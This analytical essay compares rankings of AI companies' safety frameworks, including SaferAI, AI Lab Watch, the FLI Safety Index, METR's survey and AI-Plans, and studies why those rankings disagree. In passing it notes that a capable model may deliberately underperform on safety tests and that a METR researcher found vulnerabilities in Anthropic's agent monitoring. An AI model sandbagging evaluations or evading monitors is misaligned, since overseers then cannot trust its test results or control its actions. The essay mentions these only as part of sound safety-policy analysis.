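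The 0 from Soares counts most against Kumar's premise. The critique was that any proof of an AI system's safety rests on simplified assumptions about the world, which might fail. Segerie thought this was good, though it could have been more technical. Soares thought it was the wrong criticism, because no provable statement about a highly capable AI program would convince him that the program was safe. He gave the critique a low mark because he thought the plan had a deeper flaw than the one the critic had found. On AI-Plans, downvoting the critique for that reason would have raised the plan's ranking.

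A voter may be able to check whether a criticism is accurate without assessing the whole plan, but needs a view on whether the plan would work to judge how important the criticism is. Some contestants rated the importance of their own points between 30 and 90 out of 100. The site could multiply votes by a rating like that, but somebody would have to choose the rating, which is about as hard as judging the plan.

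It is also hard to give a single mark to a critique that makes many claims. The critique of the DeepMind preferences paper won first prize. The unnamed judge thought it contained a lot of useful information but also several false or ungrounded claims that deserved 0, and settled on 5.

### The discussion on LessWrong

When Kumar posted his proposal on LessWrong, the most detailed reply came from a reader who had thought about building something similar there. The reader liked the idea but pointed out that voting only helps if the first voters have good judgement. Successful critics get heavier votes, so the first voters also influence whose votes count for more later. Kumar was considering letting long-standing users spend their points instead of gaining ever more voting weight. He also planned to give researchers a slightly heavier vote from the start if they linked their accounts on research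 sites and a moderator approved. This would probably have helped, though moderators would then decide whose judgement gets the extra weight.

Good judges were hard to find in any case. After the first contest produced more than 40 critiques, Kumar wrote *Looking for judges for critiques of Alignment Plans* to ask for help assessing the final 11.

The reader's deeper worry was that a web page cannot carry enough context. At least one person said it took many hours of conversation with a particular researcher to understand his plan even fairly well. The reader was unsure that even a 200-page document on eliciting latent knowledge (getting an AI system to reveal what it knows) had fully conveyed its ideas. If that is typical, only people close to the work can criticise it well. The December contest offers a little support for this, because NicholasKees and janus won second prize for a critique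 of their own plan, *Cyborgism*. Under Kumar's original formula, pointing out the plan's weaknesses would have lowered its rank.

Kumar replied that a failure to communicate is itself a vulnerability, because a serious plan should make clear what it is, which problems it aims to solve and how. An author who gets this criticism can write a better version. The standard is fair for a document that the public is supposed to rely on, but harsh for early research, where an obscure but promising proposal could rank below a clear one that would never work.

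The reader also doubted that "plan" and "criticism" were the right categories. A lot of research investigates one topic that might be useful in some larger plan. If the criticism is that the work assumes something nobody has established, it may make sense to investigate the assumption and leave the plan alone. Most works in the December contest were research papers of this kind. One critique was of Anthropic's paper on Constitutional AI, a method in which an AI system uses written principles to give feedback on a model's answers. The critics conceded that the paper offered incremental improvements and was not meant to "solve alignment", and that judging it by that standard was not constructive.

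Finally, the reader predicted that many authors would find the criticisms annoying and irrelevant, and might not want to be ranked at all. Kumar later answered that quite a few researchers had posted their own plans. Those researchers were presumably the ones who most wanted feedback, and other people could post plans on an author's behalf.

### Research proposals and company policies on one list

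Kumar wanted the ranking to show newcomers which companies had the least problematic plans, and he expected nobody to want to work for the company at the bottom. But the December contest covered eight works, and none was a safety framework. Three were papers from DeepMind, one of them written with Oxford, and OpenAI and Anthropic had one paper each. The site would need a rule for combining papers like these into a score for each company. If it added up the criticism, DeepMind would do worse for having published more.

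Listing safety frameworks next to research proposals would create a bigger problem, because the same criticism can matter much more for one than for the other. Research proposals are normally untested on highly capable models, but it is alarming if a company relies on an untested technique to make such a model safe to release. The criticism that a company can change the document whenever it likes is serious for a framework but irrelevant to a research paper. If a framework has 10 points of criticism and a proposal for AI debate has 20, the difference does not show which is better, because they serve different purposes.

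Ranking research proposals and company frameworks on one scale requires deciding what the ranking is for. Someone deciding which research ideas to fund can compare the proposals with each other and leave out most frameworks. Someone deciding which company to trust with a dangerous model can compare the frameworks, and should count a research paper only if the company has committed to using the technique. Both kinds of document could be scored on whether following them would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, but nearly all would score close to zero, because prevention requires both techniques that work and companies that use them.

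Documents also differ in how much they give critics to attack. Larsen (2026) makes a related point in *Plan A* about proposals for getting the world through a period of extremely fast AI progress. He argues that abstract proposals are harder to assess because nobody has explored their trade-offs in detail, and that they are more likely to contain hidden contradictions.

Counting criticisms would tend to favour vague proposals. If a framework sets a numerical threshold, critics can object to the number, the test and what the company will do if a model crosses the threshold. If it promises only "appropriate measures", they may have just one complaint, that it is too vague. If each of the three objections counts for 3 points and the vagueness complaint counts for 5, the vague framework ranks higher because it has 5 points against it rather than 9. A fixed list of criteria like SaferAI's handles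 this better, because a company gets no credit for a threshold it has not set.

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) catalogues research agendas. A separate table covers the large companies and gives the average of each company's safety scores from Stein-Perlman, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute.

### What AI-Plans became

AI-Plans started with very little money. Kumar received three donations for it, of $500, $5,000 and $370, through Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects. In 2023, Austin Chen, who helps to run Manifund, doubted that AI-Plans would attract many users, because such a platform is of little use until it has a lot of them. When he approved a later funding request, he thought it had made good progress. Still, in January 2024 it had about 100 plans, roughly a tenth of Kumar's target.

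By 2025 the project was putting much of its effort into events. It held hackathons on testing AI systems, and in August it launched a five-week research programme, which it advertised in *Directly Try Solving Alignment for 5 weeks*. The programme attracted 298 signups but started two weeks late because Kumar had underestimated how long it would take to give each applicant personal feedback. He wrote afterwards that he had marketed the programme acceptably but run it extremely badly.

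The project then turned to legal work. It organised the *AI Safety Law-a-Thon* for 25 and 26 October 2025, in London and online, where technical researchers would help lawyers prepare a risk assessment for a legal claim against a large AI company. More than 45 lawyers signed up within days of the announcement. Kumar later wrote that AI-Plans was making courses that teach companies' lawyers to sue AI developers and negotiate better contracts with them, and that alignment research was now "a much lower priority". He hopes the lawsuits will make it harder for AI companies to raise money and train new models.

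## The case against ranking the plans at all

A ranking shows how companies compare, but not whether any of them is safe. When AI Lab Watch launched in 2024, a commenter who welcomed it raised this point and hoped readers would use the site to compare companies and not take a high score as proof of responsibility. The site listed helpful actions and checked which companies had taken them, but it didn't set a score above which a catastrophe became unlikely. As the commenter understood it, the site also took no position on whether a responsible company would be trying to build human-level AI at all under present conditions.

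Suppose one company's work carries a 2% chance of a global catastrophe and its rival's carries 10%. A perfect ranking would put the first company on top. But if the highest acceptable chance is one in 100,000, both companies should stop, and the ranking doesn't show that.

### Better than the others and still inadequate

As the Bletchley summit opened in 2023, Nate Soares, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) president who later judged critiques for AI-Plans, looked briefly at the policies that six companies had written for the British government. He concluded that none was close to adequate and that all of them implied huge and unnecessary risks to civilisation. But he thought some were importantly better than others, and he ranked Anthropic first, slightly ahead of OpenAI. DeepMind and Microsoft followed after a wide gap, then Amazon after another, and Meta came a distant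 last.

Matthew Gray, who worked with Soares on this exercise, read the policies more closely. He ranked OpenAI level with Anthropic and persuaded Soares to move DeepMind above Microsoft. The order changed, but Soares still judged the policies inadequate because he believed that any technical progress towards smarter-than-human AI currently carries an unacceptable risk. A company could not have met that standard by writing a better policy while continuing that work.

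Gray also doubted that the documents contained much a rater could use. One company offered up to $15,000 to people who reported security flaws and another offered up to $20,000, and he asked whether that difference mattered. He and Soares both wanted to look at what companies do as well as what they write.

Soares proposed that a panel of independent actuaries estimate how much risk each company imposes on the world. Their estimates would help decide whether a company may continue. In a purer version of the idea, they would help decide how large a premium the company should pay to the people it endangers. The estimates would still rank the companies, but in units that anyone could compare with a limit.

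In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025) describe in more detail what an adequate framework would contain. The paper is part of a MIRI series in which authors speak only for themselves. They think a company should estimate the total risk its approach poses to society and halt if that risk exceeds the expected benefits. It would have to ask how likely it is to fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, to miss one in testing, or to find one it cannot protect against. It would then estimate the risk that remains after all its protections. None of the five frameworks they read, dated December 2023 to March 2025, provided for estimating any probabilities.

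Collman and colleagues show the problem by inserting words into the companies' sentences. For example, Google DeepMind described protections for models that "pose" risks of severe harm, and they add that these are only the models DeepMind has assessed as posing such risks. The addition matters because a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. Users may later get more out of the model, and a capable enough model may deliberately underperform on the test. A company could therefore earn more points for clear thresholds even if its tests failed to show when a model had crossed them.

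Still, Collman and colleagues spend most of their analysis on Anthropic and DeepMind, which they say have the stronger frameworks. They praise Anthropic for admitting that it cannot fully trust its tests, but criticise it for deleting a promise, which no other company had made, to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. These distinctions are useful to people choosing an employer or a supplier, even if every framework on the list is inadequate.

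A ranking can show both which company's plan is best and whether any plan is good enough, if its raters grade against a fixed standard. The Future of Life Institute's review panel did this in July 2026. It ranked Anthropic first with a C+ and gave most companies a D or lower on existential safety. Panellists called even the industry's constructive efforts in that area "entirely inadequate".

That answers much of the objection, but the letters do not show which grade is good enough. American schools often treat a D as a pass, so it is an odd grade for something entirely inadequate, and a reader cannot tell whether a company with a B would be safe enough to trust. The Institute could mark a minimum acceptable grade, but people who disagree about the danger would set it at very different levels. Soares would presumably pass only companies that had stopped.

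### Describing the plans without scoring them

METR compares the frameworks without scoring them. For each of the nine elements in its survey, METR explains the element, quotes what the companies wrote about it, and adds relevant passages from the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53. On its index of company policies, METR says that listing a document does not mean endorsing it and that it hopes to enable "more dialogue, comparison, and critique".

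The thresholds for biological weapons show what this preserves. The table summarises some of the wording that METR quotes.

| Company | Whom the model would have to help | To do what |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Google DeepMind | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause additional expected harm at severe scale |
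| Microsoft | Someone of medium skill, such as a science education | Develop and deliver a known weapon |
| Magic | A non-expert | Make a viable pandemic agent |
| G42 | Someone with only introductory experience of biology | Develop a biological weapon |

A model probably has to be more capable to bring a beginner all the way to a weapon than to help someone with a science education, so G42's threshold would trigger its protections later than Microsoft's if all else were equal. But companies' thresholds also differ in the harm they describe. Magic's requires the model to help a non-expert produce something that could cause a pandemic, while OpenAI's only requires it to help a novice create a known threat.

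The companies also measure the help their models give against different baselines. OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind compares it with a world without generative AI. Under either baseline, a company can't argue that its new model adds little danger because rival models already give the same help. A rater has to reduce these details to a few points, and a reader who sees only the points cannot recover them.

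The legal passages are similarly useful. The EU's Code requires measurable tiers of risk, while Microsoft says in its framework that it prefers qualitative thresholds because they are more flexible. METR quotes both and leaves readers to decide whether Microsoft's thresholds are measurable enough.

What METR leaves undone is telling anyone which framework is better. A reader in a hurry could count the elements that METR finds in each framework, which gives the following totals out of nine:

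- Anthropic, Google DeepMind, G42, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI: 9
- Amazon: 8
- Magic: 7
- xAI: 6
- Naver and NVIDIA: 5
- Cohere: 4

METR has good reason not to add up its table. The total would put G42 level with Anthropic, because METR records whether an element is present, not how strong it is. But few job seekers can work out whether G42's threshold is stricter than Magic's. Readers who want an answer will get one somehow, and a crude count or a company's reputation is likely to be a worse guide than a ranking by someone who has read the frameworks.

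METR's survey also involves judgement, since METR chose the nine elements and decided what counts as having one. In other work, it judges companies openly. In early 2026, it published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR also offers to help companies with their frameworks, so if it scored those frameworks, it might be grading documents it had helped to write.

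A report can include both scores and descriptions, as the AI Safety Index does, and a reader who distrusts its grades can still use the grading sheets. METR's survey would be a good check on those sheets, because METR had no grade to justify when it chose what to quote.

### The company that does not compete

Anthropic popularised the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that safety and commercial success can go together, and its rivals have to follow. Rankings rely on a similar mechanism. The Future of Life Institute hopes that comparing companies publicly will put their reputations at stake and so counteract the commercial pressure to neglect safety.

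Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, argued in his newsletter *Clear-Eyed AI* in April 2025 that such a race needs a set of minimum safety practices. He accepts that competition leads to some improvements. OpenAI and Anthropic were both dealing with untrustworthy behaviour in their models at the time, and he expected that once one company found a fix, the other would have to find one quickly. But making sure that nobody acts unsafely requires every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices, and competitive pressure doesn't guarantee that.

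Adler's example is the safety framework itself, which Anthropic often cites as a success of the race to the top. Meta published its framework in February 2025, 17 months after Anthropic's. Even this may overstate the effect of competition, because February 2025 was the deadline that companies had agreed with governments in Seoul. Adler credits Anthropic with not claiming, as far as he knows, that a race to the top is sufficient.

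A made-up example shows how much a single holdout matters. Suppose five companies each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then about 23%. If competition gets four of the companies down to 1% and the fifth ignores it, the total falls to about 9%. That is a large improvement and a good reason to maintain the competitive pressure. But more than half of the remaining risk comes from the fifth company, and the total cannot fall below 5% however well the others do.

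A company that refuses to make a commitment can also lead others to abandon theirs. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes two people at Anthropic on why the company gave up its binding pause commitment in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous capabilities, though he did not believe this had led the company to make unreasonable calls. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, said Anthropic could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because it applied to Anthropic alone.

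People who favour the race to the top can point out that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published frameworks, and that pressure comes from more than one company. Noam Brown of OpenAI has criticised Anthropic's tests for ruling out dangerous abilities in AI research. Neither point helps with a company that ignores the criticism. The Future of Life Institute, which publishes the Index, seems to agree that rankings are not enough. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, reports that the institute's president, Max Tegmark, blames the lack of regulation.

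### What rankings could give to law

Rankings may be more useful for setting Adler's floor than for replacing it, because somebody has to decide what the floor requires. The state laws passed so far largely leave that decision to the companies. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes that examiners check both whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework meets a minimum federal standard. Accredited private firms could eventually help with the first check, but ARI would never let the government delegate the second.

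Under the blueprint, a regulator would periodically update the minimum standard, drawing on companies' published commitments, the government's technical analysis, independent safety research and its own inspection results. No update could lower the margin of safety. If one company demonstrated a stronger protection, the regulator could require it of every company in the next cycle, including those that had never tried to compete on safety.

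Rankings contain much of what such a regulator would need, although ARI does not mention them as a source. SaferAI's 65 criteria break a framework into parts that an examiner could check, and the scores show which parts at least one company already does well. The regulator would have to avoid treating the best existing practice as good enough, the mistake Soares warned against. ARI says that what companies have shown is feasible should inform the standard without capping it. Companies might keep quiet about a new protection if they expected it to become mandatory, although a market leader could welcome a rule that its rivals would struggle to meet.

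A law might need less detail. Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* compares New York's AI bill with the state's rules on consumer data, which require companies to take reasonable security measures and let the Attorney General sue those that do not. As Transformer describes it, the bill would bar a company from releasing a model if the company's own tests found an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. To decide what is unreasonable, a court would still need some idea of what careful companies do, and a published comparison would help.

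There is less agreement on who should write the standard. Gallagher reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball thinks the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define best practices, and that technologists should lead. She accepts that policymakers should probably not write the technical details, but she does not want the companies to write them either. She points to American accounting, where an expert nonprofit sets the rules under a federal regulator's supervision.

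The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) describes a plan closer to self-regulation, modelled on the body that oversees American brokers and investment firms. The three companies lead the Index, so outside rankings could help show whether the new body asks for more than its founders already do.

A national law or an industry body would also have limited reach. The three companies that failed the 2026 Index were xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. An American standard could bind xAI directly, but it might affect the other two only through their business in the United States.

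The American government has begun to restrict model releases without a public standard. *What Should Be Done*, a 2026 essay, describes how the administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and how OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. The essay complains that nobody, including the administration, seems to know what a company must do to win approval. With a published list of criteria like SaferAI's, a company could at least see what it had failed to do.

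## Why do rankings disagree?

In December 2025 the AI Safety Index ranked Meta below Google DeepMind and xAI, but SaferAI's study, which scores only companies' written frameworks, ranked Meta above both. The table shows the relative order of the five companies that appear in all three of SaferAI's study, AI Lab Watch and the Index.

| Company | SaferAI, 2025 study | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 | Index, July 2025 | Index, December 2025 | Index, July 2026 |
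|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| xAI | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

Anthropic comes first in every column, but no other company keeps the same place throughout.

Two raters can disagree because they look at different things, judge the same thing differently, or give it different weight. Research on a much older kind of company rating has measured how much each of these contributes.

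### Ratings of corporate sustainability

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares how six agencies rated the environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance of the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlation between two agencies' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship. A company in the top tenth for one agency could be below average for another.

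Credit ratings from different agencies, by contrast, have a correlation of 0.99. The agencies all estimate roughly the same thing, the chance that a borrower will default, and they work from mature accounting standards. ESG performance has no agreed definition, and companies have wide discretion over what they report. Both problems also apply to AI safety.

To find the causes, Berg and colleagues obtained all 709 indicators behind the ratings and sorted them into 64 categories, such as water use, lobbying and product safety. They averaged each agency's indicators within a category, then used regression to estimate how much the agency's overall rating depended on each category. These estimates reproduced the original ratings well, explaining between 79% and 99% of the variation. The disagreement then split into three parts:

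- Scope (38%): one agency covers something that another leaves out, such as lobbying.
- Measurement (56%): two agencies cover the same thing but use different indicators. One might judge labour practices by staff turnover, for example, and another by the number of lawsuits.
- Weight (6%): two agencies count the same category differently in the total.

Some of the disagreement was about facts anyone could look up. Scores for whether a company's chair and chief executive were different people had a correlation of only 0.59. On lobbying, two agencies' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

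Part of the measurement problem was a "rater effect", in which an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores.

These percentages may not hold for AI companies. The AI rankings have only five companies in common, far too few for the same calculation, and the Index's reviewers keep their weights private. But all three kinds of disagreement are easy to find in the AI rankings.

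### What each ranking covers

SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. When Stelling and colleagues compared their results with other rankings, AI Lab Watch had Meta at 5% and Google DeepMind at 20%. They attribute the difference to counting only what a framework explicitly commits a company to do, while the other rankings also count things like safety research and model cards.

SaferAI gave Meta's framework the highest score of the twelve for risk modelling (41%) because it describes specific threats, such as a fully automated attack on a well-defended corporate network. Meta's framework also makes more detailed commitments to monitor models after release than Google DeepMind's, which relies more on discretionary wording, such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". SaferAI gives less credit for such wording than for firm commitments.

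The figures from AI Lab Watch support this explanation. In July 2025, about 8 of Google DeepMind's 21 points came from its safety research and another 8 from its risk assessment. AI Lab Watch credits companies for what they have done in these areas, whereas SaferAI credits them only for what they promise in their frameworks. Without those two categories, Google DeepMind would have had about 5 points, roughly the same as Meta's total.

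Differences in coverage don't fully explain why the rankings disagree. The Index's safety-frameworks domain covers the same four topics as SaferAI's study and draws on SaferAI's evidence. Yet Meta scored higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's study and lower in the Index's domain, where Google DeepMind got a C and Meta a C- in July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Index's reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling, as SaferAI had, but found its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate. They also credited Google DeepMind for tying its security measures to levels defined by RAND, a research organisation.

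Timing may explain some of the disagreement. SaferAI finished its assessment before February 2026, while the Index's reviewers had documents from Google DeepMind and Meta dated April 2026. Still, the result suggests that two raters can disagree about the two companies even when they assess the same topics.

Coverage can also change a company's position within a single ranking. In July 2026, xAI came seventh of nine in the Index overall but fifth on safety frameworks alone. It ranked behind Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall mostly because of the current-harms domain, where it got an F and they each got a C-. That difference accounts for at least 0.17 of the 0.23 points between xAI and Z.ai.

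xAI fell from fourth of eight companies in December 2025 to seventh when the panel graded again in June 2026. The fall is not evidence that its written plan got worse, because the August 2025 version of its framework was current both times. Between the two rankings, the Institute added two indicators to the current-harms domain, and xAI failed to return the Institute's survey for the first time since the Index began.

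Both narrow and broad scopes are defensible. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, covered all public documents. It later restricted itself to frameworks, partly because companies differ greatly in how much they publish, so counting everything could favour the larger ones. Stelling and colleagues also point out that a research paper may describe something the company no longer does. For example, Anthropic described an open-ended search for flaws in its models in 2022, but if its framework does not include a commitment to continue, a rater cannot tell whether it still does this. However, under the narrower scope, a company gets no credit for good work that its framework does not mention.

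### How each item is measured

Two rankings can have categories with similar names and still measure different things. In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave xAI 28% and Google DeepMind 13% for sharing information on risks. The July 2026 Index gave xAI a D and Google DeepMind a B- for information sharing. The companies may have changed between the two rankings, but the categories also differ. AI Lab Watch scored companies on whether they share information on incidents, risks and capabilities. The Index also counts whether they publish the instructions given to their models, whether they answered the Institute's survey and what they say about regulation.

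Even a detailed checklist leaves room for judgement. SaferAI's raters scored each of the 65 criteria at 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. A framework gets 25% for addressing a criterion "partially" and 50% for addressing it "moderately". Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between the two is not always sharp and that reasonable evaluators might disagree.

A difference of one point between companies is too small to depend on. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising a company's score on one of them from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to its total. Three such changes would be enough to put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta, or OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. SaferAI had two further researchers review every score and published its reasoning for all 780, so anyone who suspects a mistake can check.

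Rankings differ in how they treat companies that have not published a safety framework. SaferAI leaves these companies out. The Index covers four of them, and in July 2026 its panel gave Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D- for their safety frameworks, and DeepSeek and Mistral an F.

The grading sheets for this domain do little to explain why. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud share a single column, headed "No Public Safety Framework". For risk identification, analysis, treatment and decision-making, the sheets list the same evidence for all three. Most of it comes from safety commitments that all three have signed, published by a research institute under China's industry ministry. The sheets include a note that these commitments are "just for reference". Mistral has a separate column, which quotes the commitments it signed at the Seoul summit.

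According to the Future of Life Institute's report, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral all got some credit for signing commitments, and reviewers raised the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud slightly because they have dedicated safety teams. The Institute separately credits Alibaba Cloud with a safety strategy that involves both its model developers and its security team. Z.ai answered the Institute's survey, which includes questions about safety teams, but DeepSeek and Mistral did not, so they may have had less chance to get the same credit.

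A dedicated team is good to have, but it is not a framework. A reader who sees Z.ai's D- could easily think the company has a poor framework, when it has none. The grade also puts Z.ai only one step below xAI, which got a D for a published framework with numerical thresholds. The effect on the overall ranking is small, though. Scoring both companies at zero in this domain would lower their overall scores by 0.12 to 0.17 points each, and they would still rank ahead of xAI.

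Researchers who study ESG ratings face the same choice. When an agency had no data on a company in some category, Berg and colleagues entered a zero, acknowledging that this assumes missing data mean poor performance. For these four AI companies, a zero is a reasonable measure of how much they have promised in frameworks of their own, since they have none, but a less reasonable measure of how carefully they work.

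The rater effect could also affect the AI rankings. One person did all the scoring for AI Lab Watch, and the Index's reviewers could grade the same company in several domains. A reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as the careful company might give it higher grades for both governance and testing. Several raters who share that impression would then agree without having confirmed it separately. The Institute could check for this by comparing individual reviewers' grades across domains.

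### How much each item counts

SaferAI weights its four dimensions (risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance) equally. Stelling and colleagues publish the score for each dimension, so readers can recalculate the total with any one dropped and the other three weighted equally. The table shows the results for seven of the twelve companies, in percent.

| Company | All four | Without identification | Without analysis | Without treatment | Without governance |
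|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34 | 37.0 | 38.7 | 32.0 | 29.3 |
| OpenAI | 33 | 33.7 | 35.0 | 31.7 | 32.7 |
| G42 | 24 | 26.7 | 26.3 | 24.3 | 19.7 |
| Meta | 21 | 20.7 | 19.3 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| Google DeepMind | 20 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 18.3 | 23.3 |
| Microsoft | 18 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 15.0 | 16.0 |
| xAI | 16 | 14.0 | 14.3 | 19.7 | 16.0 |

The published dimension scores are whole numbers, so gaps of less than a point may be due to rounding.

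Governance affects the ranking most at the top. Without it, OpenAI moves more than three points ahead of Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind tie, and G42 drops from third to fifth. If the other three dimensions share the remaining weight equally, Anthropic stays ahead of OpenAI only while governance counts for more than about 19% of the total.

There is a good case for giving governance a lot of weight, because thresholds are of little use if nobody has the authority to enforce them. But someone who mainly wants to know whether a company has identified the right dangers and set clear limits could reasonably put OpenAI first.

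Lower in the ranking, the order depends even more on the weights. Dropping risk identification puts Google DeepMind behind Microsoft, and dropping risk treatment instead puts it behind xAI. But OpenAI stays ahead of Meta, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under any weighting of the four dimensions, because it scores higher than they do on each one. Anthropic stays ahead of G42 for the same reason.

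When governance is left out, the ranking of all twelve companies still has a correlation of about 0.95 with the original. This fits Berg and colleagues' finding that weights account for a small share of the disagreement. Reweighting mostly swaps companies that were already close, although those swaps can change which company comes first.

G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, needs separate treatment because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, as Stelling and colleagues disclose in two footnotes. G42 came third, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. It scored highest on governance, where its 38% was second only to Anthropic's 49%.

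A framework written with help from people who have firm views on what frameworks should contain will probably do well on their checklist, even if they score it fairly. SaferAI's checklist is therefore a less independent test of G42 than of the other companies, though this does not mean that SaferAI scored G42 generously. AI Lab Watch and the Index do not cover G42, and METR's survey has no scores, so none of them can be used to check SaferAI's score. The safest course is to ignore G42's position, and doing so does not affect any other company's score.

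### How closely the rankings agree

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. For each company, take the difference d between its positions in the two rankings and square it. With n companies, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

For five companies, the denominator is 120. Anthropic and OpenAI hold the same positions in SaferAI's study and the December 2025 Index. Meta is third in one and fifth in the other, which gives a squared difference of 4, while Google DeepMind and xAI each move by one place. The squared differences add up to 6, so the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. In the July 2026 edition, only Meta and Google DeepMind are in a different order than in SaferAI's study, so the sum falls to 2 and the correlation rises to 0.9.

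Both figures are higher than the average of 0.54 for ESG ratings, but they come from only five companies, while the ESG average comes from 924. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders. If one ranking were random, the correlation would be at least 0.7 in 14 of those orders (about 12%) and at least 0.9 in 5 of them (about 4%). A correlation of 0.9 is therefore better evidence of real agreement, but it still depends on very few companies.

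Tiny differences in score can also change the correlation a lot. It rose from 0.7 to 0.9 because Meta and xAI swapped places in the Index. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute had scored xAI at 1.17 and Meta at 1.10. If Meta had scored 0.08 points more, the correlation would have been 0.9 then too.

The agreement also comes mostly from the top two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. If two rankings of five companies have the same first and second, their correlation is at least 0.6, even if the other three are in opposite order. If the other three were in random order, the correlation would average 0.8. Among Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI alone, the correlation between SaferAI and the Index was −0.5 in December 2025 and 0.5 in July 2026, which shows little reliable agreement about those three.

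The rankings agree on the top companies, but they are not fully independent of one another. The Index uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six domains, and AI Lab Watch's tracking of safety research for part of another, so a mistake in the shared evidence could affect more than one ranking.

### What holds under every method

Anthropic and OpenAI rank above Meta and xAI in SaferAI's study, in AI Lab Watch, in all three editions of the Index since July 2025, and in every column of the reweighted table. Someone using these rankings to choose between OpenAI and xAI would get the same answer from any of them.

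Anthropic's lead over Google DeepMind is nearly as solid. SaferAI scored Anthropic at least as high as Google DeepMind on every dimension. The other two rankings also put Anthropic ahead overall, although Google DeepMind did better in a few AI Lab Watch categories.

All three raters also think even the best company falls far short. The highest score was 34% from SaferAI, 27% from AI Lab Watch and a C+ from the Index. These scales are not comparable, and SaferAI says its criteria are aspirational. But it also calculated that a company matching the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so the leaders could do much better using practices that already exist.

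Anthropic comes first in every published ranking, but it would not under every reasonable method. OpenAI leads SaferAI's table if governance counts for less than about 19% of the total score. OpenAI was also slightly ahead on risk assessment in the July 2026 Index.

Second place is less settled. AI Lab Watch ranked Google DeepMind ahead of OpenAI in July 2025. That same month, *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review* (Hardin, 2025) reported the opposite order in the Index. Google DeepMind ranks above xAI in all five published orderings, but it would fall below xAI on SaferAI's criteria if risk treatment were excluded.

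The order of Meta and Google DeepMind depends on whether the rater counts research and testing, how strictly it treats words like "may", and which version of each framework it reads. Meta and xAI have changed places even within the Index. Positions near the bottom shift too, with Alibaba moving from last of eight in December 2025 (Fortune, 2025) to sixth of nine in July 2026.

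## Does a better plan on paper mean safer conduct?

A ranking based on documents will score a company too low if it takes precautions it never writes down, and too high if it makes promises it doesn't keep. Stelling and colleagues accept that SaferAI's study could contain both errors, and they argue that outsiders cannot tell these companies apart without independent audits. A company can also keep a promise that does little good. For example, SaferAI gives credit for a capability threshold even if the company has set it too high to identify a dangerous model before release.

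A company can more easily promise safety measures if none of its models is dangerous enough to need them. On 24 of SaferAI's 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leaders in AI capability. NVIDIA, for example, scored 75% on emergency procedures, against 50% for Anthropic, because it promises regular safety drills. The leaders may have something to learn from these companies, but Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies with less advanced models face less pressure to follow their written plans.

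### Promises to the White House

In 2023, fifteen AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing models, protecting their weights and watermarking AI-generated content. Apple joined them in July 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for public evidence that the sixteen companies had kept their commitments.

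The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. For example, they split the passage on societal risks into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024, ignoring press reports and leaks. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

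| Company | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80% |
| Google | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 15 | 50% |
| Cohere | 13 | 43% |
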